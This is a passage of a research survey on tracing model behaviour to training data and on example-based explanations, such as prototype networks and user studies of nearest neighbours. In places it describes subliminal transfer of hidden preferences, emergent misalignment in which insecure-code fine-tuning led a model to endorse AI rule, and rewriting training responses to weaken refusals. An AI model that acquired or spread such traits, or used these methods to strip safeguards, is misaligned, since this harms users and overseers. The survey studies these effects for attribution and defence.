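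Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism by which a student model could learn a preference from data that looks unrelated to it. They found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's representations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model produced the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more than half of the preference. The same shift can meaningfully change what a model says about animals while also accidentally affecting which numbers it chooses.

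Hadley and Gultepe found such a shift in students only when the teacher's preference had been created by adding a direction to its representations. When the teacher was given written instructions instead, students learned the preference without the shift. Blank and colleagues tested for the student's shift mainly in two other models, so their mechanism may hold only for some models.

The preference may also be spread across the whole collection of lists. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then generated new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In Pythia, these artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo they produced 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger models found that similar shuffling mostly destroyed the effect. Where the preference is transmitted through these frequencies, showing someone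 three lists would explain very little, because they couldn't detect a slight excess of certain numbers from so few.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that individual lists matter little. They scored each list by how much more probable it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. This score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of training on that list for one step. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. The score predicted the effect of many lists much better than the effect of one, although the figures are not directly comparable because averaging removes noise and there were only ten groups.

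### Searching for the responsible lists

None of these studies ran a nearest-neighbour search from the student's answer, so the results described here are inferred. The word "owl" has nothing in common with a list of numbers, so BM25 could match only incidental words in the instructions that accompany the lists, and embedding search would probably rank the lists by equally irrelevant details. If the search also covered the model's original training data, it would return passages about owls. These would look like a good explanation, but the model had learned from them before it acquired the preference.

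Searching the model's own representations would probably not help either. Hadley and Gultepe compared the average representation of 512 lists from a biased teacher with that of 512 ordinary lists and found no trace of the teacher's preferred animal in the difference. Gradients showed a trace in Gemma and a weaker one in Llama, but only when the teacher's preference came from an added direction. Even then, the researchers could recognize the trace because they already knew which direction to look for.

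Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested whether gradient methods could find the responsible lists. They ranked the lists for three models and three animals per model, then trained new students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths. Influence functions worked well for a Qwen model's preference for dogs, where training on the top 30% of lists had the same effect as training on all of them. They worked less well for the same model's preference for elephants. For an OLMo model, ranking whole lists was almost useless for every animal except dogs.

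Scoring individual tokens gave better results, perhaps because the relevant tokens are spread thinly across many lists. The cosine of gradients had near-perfect scores on the same-class test for similarity measures, but it had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

Sometimes the cause lies outside the training text. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own continuations of ordinary text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The students acquired the preference although the text never referred to the animal. Much of the effect came from the probabilities for animal names, which a search of the text would not find.

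### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code could endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. This did not happen when the training data said the code was for educational purposes, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The same kind of code can therefore have different effects depending on its stated purpose, and a search that compared only the code would miss the difference.

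One proposed explanation is that the model already has a representation of a harmful character, and that strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples. The model would then answer other questions as that character, without drawing on any particular piece of code.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied which questions the change affects. The researchers wrote prompts on three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) for four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on harmful responses for one combination of subject and task, then tested them on all twelve combinations. Harmful behaviour spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do.

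After fine-tuning, harmful answers also tended to be more common on prompts that a language model rated as leaving more room for a coherent but harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves such room, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves little. The language model rated the prompts without seeing any answers.

These results suggest how a nearest-neighbour search could mislead, though Askin and colleagues did not run one. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on harmful medical advice mixed with harmless summaries of financial news, and the model then gives dangerous financial advice. A search by subject would probably return the news summaries, although the medical advice is the more likely cause. If all the fine-tuning data were insecure code, the search could only return code, and the order in which it ranked the programs would mean little.

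Training on good responses for almost any combination of subject and task also reversed the behaviour, reducing harmful answers to near zero across a broad set of prompts. This fits a change in general disposition better than comparison with stored cases, because a model comparing cases should have needed good examples near each kind of bad one.

Askin and colleagues also studied subliminal transfer of harmful behaviour. Changing the training data while keeping the same teacher altered how much harmful behaviour the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the behaviour affected most. Someone who saw only the training examples would therefore miss part of the cause.

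Even when every training example is harmful, some contribute more to misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned an OLMo model on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that share. Deleting the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered the share to about 40%, and deleting the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an example's influence did not depend on its text alone.

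In a mixture of good and bad advice, a classifier of harmful text separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 out of 1, while influence functions scored 0.9171. But deleting the examples chosen by influence functions changed the model's behaviour at least as much as deleting those chosen by the classifier, so the examples easiest to recognize as bad advice were not necessarily the ones that most affected the model.

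### Replacing the test answer with a direction

An ordinary influence function starts from a single answer, so it can pick up incidental features of that answer rather than the behaviour someone wants to explain. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a direction in the network's representations that stands for a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing a model's representations when it does and doesn't show the trait.

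Let a(x) be the representation of a test input at the chosen layer and v the direction. The dot product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. With H as the Hessian and g(z) as the training example's gradient, as before:

estimated fall in the trait after deleting z = −(1/n) ∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹g(z)

This is the influence formula with the gradient of the trait in place of the gradient of the test loss. It has a minus sign because it predicts a fall in the trait instead of a rise in the loss.

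Kowal and colleagues show that two cheaper methods approximate this formula. If one leaves out the Hessian and the other terms that describe how parameters affect representations, what remains is roughly how far the training response would push the model's representation along v:

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

vector filter = v · a(training response)

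Suppose two training responses have values of 5 and 3 along v, and the model's own responses to the same prompts have values of 4.5 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher because it has the larger value, but projection difference ranks the second higher because it differs from the model's own response by 3, compared with 0.5 for the first. The model already responds to the first prompt in much the same way, so it has less to learn from that example.

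The researchers tested the methods on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They deleted the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest, retrained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and had a language model score how evil the retrained model's answers were. The table shows the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to calculate the Hessian.

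| Method | Seconds | Result for "evil" in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 | Worse than Concept Influence on all four datasets |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Best on all four |
| Projection difference | 142 | Good on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on mathematics |
| Vector filter | 57 | Good on opinions and medical advice, sometimes failed on mathematics |

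Other methods beat Concept Influence in some tests. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. In a test on real conversations, the vector filter was best overall. Training on the 5% of conversations this filter ranked safest gave a score of 67 for following instructions, the same as training on all of them, and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

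The vector filter is close to a nearest-neighbour search that uses the trait's direction as its query, so its failures are the best available evidence of how well such a search would work. The filter succeeded when the training data resembled the behaviour, as bad medical advice resembles other harmful answers. But it could completely miss the responsible examples when they had little in common with the behaviour, as wrong sums have little in common with evil answers.

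Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training data by features that the network represents. One test answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. For this answer, ordinary influence functions ranked features such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality highest. The second set is more plausible, though that alone doesn't make it more faithful. Deleting data by feature and retraining also changed the trait more when Concept Influence had chosen the features.

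All of these methods except ordinary influence functions require someone to name the trait and find its direction first. The methods can help find the source of behaviour that someone has already noticed and described, but they are little use for behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

### Finding an example and knowing what in it mattered

Even finding the right training example may not show which part of it affected the model. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting influential examples changed how often models declined unanswerable questions much more than deleting or reweighting those examples did. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined after the team replaced 2.5% of the training responses with refusals.

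| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Examples predicted to encourage declining | Examples predicted to discourage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The ranking had identified questions where the response mattered, even though it predicted the effect of deleting the examples poorly. In one example near the discouraging end, the question was whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them.

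Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after changing only the responses. The scores of the examples that had supposedly discouraged declining reversed direction. A search that matched questions would return the same examples before and after the change, and a user who saw only the questions could not tell which way the examples had pushed the model. This is an inference, as Luo and colleagues did not run that search.

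Luo and colleagues compared influence functions with a search along an internal direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples that scored highest on this direction worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by influence functions when the new responses attempted an answer, but much less well when the new responses were refusals. The researchers suggest that many of these examples already contained refusals, so rewriting them changed little. The examples that most clearly resemble a behaviour may therefore be poor ones to edit when trying to strengthen it.

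The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. Rewriting the examples predicted to encourage refusal so that the responses complied lowered OLMo2-7B's score on one safety test from 0.84 to 0.42. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.63, and deleting the influential examples lowered it only to 0.83. Rewriting responses as refusals improved most of the safety scores but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

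## Networks built to decide by comparison with examples

Instead of asking whether an ordinary network compares cases, engineers can build a network that does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the case for interpretable models, in which the explanation is the calculation that produces the output:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong for some inputs.
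2. If it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%.
3. Even matching outputs don't show that the two models use the same features. A model based on race might imitate one that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, because race is correlated with both.
4. An interpretable model avoids these problems, often without any loss of accuracy.

Step 1 is too strong, because a description of one decision can leave things out without being false. Rudin's evidence for step 4 comes mainly from data with meaningful features. For instance, three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that considers over 130 factors. Rudin also suspects that most datasets allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that some are probably interpretable. The individual pixels of a photograph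 are not meaningful features. For images, Rudin's example is ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained ProtoPNet to recognize 200 species of birds. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
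2. The network compares every patch with its prototypes, which are stored lists of the same length. There are ten for each species.
3. For each prototype, it takes the squared distance d² to the closest patch and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. A species' total is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, and the species with the highest total is the answer.

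If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give similarity scores of 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against one prototype of that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against another.

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights in the sum stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Extra terms in the loss pull at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's species and push its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

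In the second stage, the training program replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph that a user can look at. The last stage adjusts only the weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each species and other species' prototypes towards zero.

Replacing the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two totals are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, the gap must be more than 13.9, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one, so the proof covers only extremely confident answers.

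The table compares ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped photographs with that of the ordinary networks it was based on.

| Base network | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Adding up the totals from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but a full explanation then involves 30 prototypes per species instead of ten.

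The process claim is true of ProtoPNet's last step by construction, because the photograph affects the answer only through its similarity to the stored patches. A list of the similarity scores and weights therefore accurately describes how the network reached its totals. Like an exemplar model, ProtoPNet stores real cases, but only a few parts of them.

### Wrapper boxes

Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes need no special training of the network, because they leave it unchanged and replace only its last layer with a simple classifier. This can be k-NN or one of two alternatives:

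- A decision tree sorts inputs into groups through a series of tests on the representation. An input gets the most common label among the training examples in its group.
- A clustering method divides the training examples into as many clusters as there are labels. An input gets the most common label in the cluster whose centre is nearest.

Su and colleagues tested these classifiers on recognizing toxic statements and on judging whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. With representations from the language model DeBERTa, the three classifiers were 82.2% to 83.7% accurate on toxic statements, compared with 82.8% for the original network. On sentence pairs, they were 90.9% to 91.9% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the original network. Across all three language models in the main tests, the largest loss of accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, for clustering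 on sentence pairs.

Two or three cluster centres can replace the last layer with little loss of accuracy, which is what we would expect if training had drawn each class's representations towards their average, as in neural collapse.

A wrapper's explanation is complete only if it includes every training example that helped determine the label. With k-NN that may be a few examples, but with three clusters it would average more than 150,000 sentence pairs. Su and colleagues describe two ways to shorten an explanation. Showing only some of the examples makes it less faithful, while using fewer examples in the decision itself may make the classifier less accurate.

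Suppose k = 5 and the neighbours of a statement, closest first, have the labels toxic, benign, benign, toxic and benign. The wrapper outputs "benign", but the nearest example is toxic. Su and colleagues suggest showing a smaller set whose majority matches the output. This would avoid confusing the user, but it could hide how close the vote was.

### Patches that look alike only to the network

Both designs actually compare representations in their final step, but an opaque network computes those representations. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if people and the network find the same patches similar. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and found cases where the network treated patches as similar that look different to people, and cases where it did the reverse.

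In the first experiment, the researchers added noise to photographs that was too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. They chose the noise to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the picture. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, and the match to the stomach scored higher. The network still named the species correctly.

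For each of 200 photographs, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move any of the five most similar prototypes. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another.

Deliberately chosen noise can fool most image networks, so the second experiment is more worrying in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs. The compression is barely visible, but when they tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply. Accuracy on the whole test set dropped from 80–82% to 45–50%. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed at around 80%, the networks recognized only about 10–20% of the birds from the affected species.

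The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to identify species. Their explanations showed a head beside a similar head, so a user would assume that the head's shape or colour mattered. The similarity score was accurate, but the explanation did not show what had produced it.

Training can reduce both problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on deliberately altered images, the noise worked on only 34% and 27% of photographs, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training images from every species reduced accuracy much less, leaving it at 76% to 78% on uncompressed photographs. The scores still depended on compression, but less than before.

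### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet based on vision transformers, to identify birds. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch they could find in photographs of cars and trained the network a little more. The best version still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when its prototypes came from birds. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

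For one seabird, the network's most important evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. This is a faithful explanation of the network's last step, because the comparison did contribute to the answer, but it doesn't tell a person anything useful about the bird.

A likely reason for the high accuracy is that similarities to about 2,000 fixed points preserve most of the information in a representation, whatever those points depict, and the last layer can learn suitable weights for those similarities. Baniecki and Biecek also searched for the car patches closest to the original prototypes, so the new prototypes could partly substitute for them. When they simply used car photographs in the normal replacement stage, the best version's accuracy was only 74.5%.

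The result doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless. But a user who sees a wing matched with a wing may wrongly assume that the network matched them because they are wings. Baniecki and Biecek call this a visual confirmation bias, and car prototypes make it easy to notice.

### Prototypes that point to the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of a photograph that matches a prototype. But the network's representation of that part also depends on pixels outside the box, because many of its convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring positions.

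Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside a prototype's box matter. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and altered only those pixels to lower that score. ProtoPNet's score fell by an average of 23.7%, and its accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

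They reduced this dependence by hiding random parts of the training images. In some versions, they also penalized the network if hiding everything outside a prototype's box changed that prototype's similarity scores. The table gives their best results for four prototype networks.

| Network | Fall in similarity, original | Fall in similarity, repaired | Accuracy on altered photographs, original | Accuracy on altered photographs, repaired |
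|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |

The repairs made the explanations more faithful without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs, and their main drawback was extra training time. The alterations were chosen to do as much damage as possible, so pixels outside the box probably matter less in ordinary use than in these tests.

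Some of the error comes from how the software draws the box. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that the boxes drawn by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree were imprecise and could make a network seem to rely on the background when it didn't. Other methods of locating the important pixels were more faithful.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) removes the problem by design. Its network divides an object into parts and computes each term of a class's score only from the patches that the explanation credits. For a single part:

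contribution = s × (share of the object that the part covers) × (cosine similarity to the class's prototype − 1)

Here s is a learned scale. If s is 10 and a wing covers a fifth of a bird, a similarity of 0.9 adds −0.2 to the score and a similarity of 0.5 adds −1. Other terms compare pairs of parts in the same way, and the score is exactly the sum of all the terms.

This guarantees that the explanation shows the region the network used, but it doesn't explain why the region matched. The explanation also shows the same part in training images of the predicted class. Those images only illustrate the class, because the score comes from a comparison with a learned prototype, not with the images.

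### What a match means

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on networks with prototypes of parts. They found that users still can't tell from a similarity score whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. Training the same network again can also produce different prototypes, and therefore different explanations. They list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people seldom use these networks. This is evidence, at least for images, against Rudin's hope that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

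Researchers have tried to make the matches clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of ProtoPNet's prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses feedback from users to split prototypes that mix several things. In a test with artificial birds, the method split one mixed prototype into two, one showing a red wing with a leg and the other showing only a leg. Splitting makes a prototype easier to describe, but a person's description may still differ from what the network responds to.

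*Beyond Patches* (2025) reports a large improvement in faithfulness, which it measures by removing the most important concepts from a decision and recording how far accuracy drops. On birds, adding a component that extracts a small set of concepts increased the drop from 4.9% to 55.6%. This shows that the decisions depended much more on the concepts in the explanation. But a small drop doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because other prototypes may supply the same evidence. Consistent with this, the scores tended to be higher when the network had fewer prototypes.

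None of these changes lets a user read the meaning of a prototype directly from the network. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues that networks with prototypes of parts rely entirely on internal representations and learn no explicit picture of what a prototype stands for. A training patch is only one example of something that matches the prototype.

Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of an image at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. This would test what the network responds to, much as cropping out the ball did for the photograph a network had labelled "basketball". They warn that asking a language model to describe the match would only produce another explanation that may be unfaithful.

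### Deleting the examples behind a decision

One form of the causal claim is easier to test on a network that decides by comparison. Su and colleagues looked for training examples whose removal would change a wrapper's answer. For each test input, they ranked the examples that supported the answer, with the closest first for k-NN. They deleted these examples in batches until the answer changed, then searched the deleted examples for a smaller set whose removal would also change it. The table shows how often they succeeded with DeBERTa's representations and the median size of the sets they found.

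| Wrapper | Toxic statements, success | Toxic statements, examples | Sentence pairs, success | Sentence pairs, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

For k-NN on toxic statements, 211 examples are about 3% of the training set. The search may not find the smallest possible set, but these numbers suggest that deleting the few neighbours in a typical explanation would seldom change the answer. The success rate for decision trees is low partly because their search considered only the training examples in the input's own group.

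Su and colleagues did not retrain the language model after each deletion, so what it had learned from the deleted examples still affected the distances between the remaining ones. This could matter a great deal, since Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization in image networks happens before the last layer.

ProtoPNet raises the same difficulty. If someone deleted the photograph behind a prototype and repeated only the replacement stage, a similar patch from another photograph could take its place. Testing what the network would have answered without the photograph requires repeating all of the training, which might change the prototypes, the weights and the similarity measure.

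## How people are helped and misled by retrieved examples

Someone who checks a classifier's decisions mainly needs to know when it is wrong. Similar training examples could help them spot errors, or could just make every answer more convincing. For a long time, hardly anyone tested which they do. Dodge quotes a survey by Keane and Kenny, who looked at 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

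### Checking labels on photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image network's labels were right. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others judged photographs of 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap highlighting part of the photograph, and another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph at the network's last convolutional layer.

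A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest also had wrong labels, because the researchers had added faint noise to fool the network. The table shows people's accuracy on all the photographs, then separately on the correctly and wrongly labeled ones without added noise.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, right labels | ImageNet, wrong labels | Dogs, all | Dogs, right labels | Dogs, wrong labels |
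|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Seeing neighbours helped people accept right labels and reject wrong ones on ImageNet. On dog images, it made people more willing to accept any label, and those shown neighbours accepted two thirds of the wrong ones. One measure of judgement, as distinct from willingness, is the share of right labels people accepted minus the share of wrong labels they accepted. With neighbours, this difference rose from 46 to 53 points on ImageNet but fell from 17 to 13 on dog images.

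Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if right and wrong labels were as common as in the original datasets. On dogs, people shown neighbours then had the highest accuracy, 82.9%. Accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.5, with no human involved, would score 81.1%. The ranking changed because anything that makes people agree more will look useful when the network is usually right. The network labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and neighbours raised people's acceptance of these labels from 87% to 97%.

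Neighbours were most useful on ImageNet when the network was wrong and unsure. People caught 89% of these errors with neighbours and 79% without. For instance, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours showed a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters don't have. When the network was wrong but confident, people caught 45% of errors with neighbours and 43% without. With dogs, the nearest images of the wrong breed often looked almost the same as the right breed, and most participants didn't know enough about dogs to tell them apart.

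Before each question, every participant also saw three typical training images of the predicted class. The study therefore measures what the nearest images add to typical ones, and may understate the effect of seeing examples compared with seeing none.

### Why an error can look reasonable

The neighbours in that study always had the predicted label, so people could not use them to tell whether another label fitted better. In a large class, at least one image will often resemble the input even if the label is wrong. Adding training images to the class can only bring the nearest one closer.

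Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran three user studies on the classification of handwritten digits, with error rates from 3% to 60%. Showing people the nearest training examples changed only how they saw the network's errors, which seemed "less incorrect". It didn't increase their trust in the network, and that trust fell as the error rate rose.

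*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) describes two experiments in which a total of 349 people rated how correct a network's labels were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the three nearest training images with their labels, and others saw three unrelated digits with labels. People who saw the nearest images rated wrong labels as more correct, with an average of 1.82 compared with 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the second, which had lower error rates. Ratings of right labels hardly differed between the groups.

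Neighbours made errors seem less wrong, but people still firmly rejected the errors. Ford and colleagues suggest that neighbours help people see that the network is working consistently from misleading data, as when the zeros nearest to a misread "6" look like sixes. If so, people should also have rated the errors as more reasonable, but neighbours had no consistent effect on answers to a separate question about this. The researchers suspect that participants understood "reasonable" in different ways, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

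People can find retrieved examples helpful while missing most of a classifier's errors. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, 96 English speakers judged labels for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. They spotted 77% of the errors on familiar digits, which they could check against their own knowledge, but only 43% on Kannada ones. Yet they rated the neighbours' helpfulness at an average of 3.71 out of 5 for wrongly labelled Kannada digits, compared with 3.49 for wrongly labelled familiar digits. Everyone in the study saw neighbours, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors without them.

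### Showing more than the predicted label

Showing neighbours from other classes can help people judge whether a network's label is correct. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people who saw only examples of the predicted bird species accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. Its own study of 60 people compared five images of the predicted species with the nearest image from each of the network's five most likely species. People's accuracy rose from 54.6% with the first display to 64.6% with the second, but they still misjudged more than a third of the labels.

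Nguyen and colleagues used the same neighbours to raise the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8% to 88.6%. They trained a second network to judge whether two images show the same species, then multiplied its score by the classifier's probability for each likely species. If the classifier gives "Caspian tern" 0.5 and "elegant tern" 0.3, and the comparison scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the answer changes to "elegant tern".

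Another remedy is to show people which neighbours the model misclassified. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to predict either whether someone earned over $50,000 or what job the person in a biography had. Participants first decided alone, then saw the same cases with a model's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation was the two nearest training examples, with their true labels and the model's predictions for them. For the other half, it showed how much each feature or word contributed to the prediction.

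The feature explanations led people to follow more of the model's wrong predictions. With examples, people followed fewer wrong predictions than with features, and were more accurate than people working alone or the model alone. Copying the neighbours' labels could not have produced this accuracy, because those labels were right for only 63% of the income cases and 60% of the biographies.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, so Chen and colleagues could see why the examples helped. People found it easier to form their own view of a case before looking at examples than before looking at highlighted words. The examples also gave them reason to doubt the model if, for example, it had predicted a high income for a similar person who in fact earned little.

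The study was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and the models were random forests (collections of decision trees), not neural networks. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples worked less well than feature explanations, and note that these studies differ in their tasks and in the kind of examples they show.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations, not retrieved examples, over about 6,250 decisions. People followed a model's predictions more often when given a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses AI models as stand-ins for people in such studies, including one where the explanation is two nearest neighbours from census data. These tests are quick to run, but researchers still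 need human participants to find out whether the same explanations mislead people.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Neighbours can help people predict a classifier's answer while making them worse at labelling the image themselves, or the reverse. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory with a classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball. In the experiment, 149 people said what each photograph showed and what they thought the classifier would call it, and were then told the classifier's answer. One group also saw the four nearest images in the second and third rounds. The table gives the average number of correct predictions of the classifier's answer out of 20.

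| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours in rounds 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The group with neighbours did significantly better, but the classifier labelled 14 photographs correctly in every round. Anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14, so a score of 14.3 shows little skill at predicting its errors.

People predicted the classifier's choice more accurately when more of the neighbours belonged to the class it would choose. They seem to have treated the neighbours as votes, which works only to the extent that the neighbours' classes agree with the classifier's choice.

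Seeing neighbours also made people worse at recognizing baseball. Participants labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first round, but only 92.4% and 93.4% once they could see neighbours. The other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a reviewer is meant to give a second opinion, and seeing neighbours made the participants' opinions less independent of the classifier.

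### When the reviewer doesn't know what to look for

A classifier can be accurate by relying on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a signal to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

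They used X-rays of hands, from which the network had to estimate bone age, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To make a network depend on a signal, they added it to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how far the network relied on it:

spurious score = Pr[ answer with the signal added = the class that had the signal, given that the answer without it was another class ]

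If a network assigns 100 hand X-rays to older age groups, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to the youngest group, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

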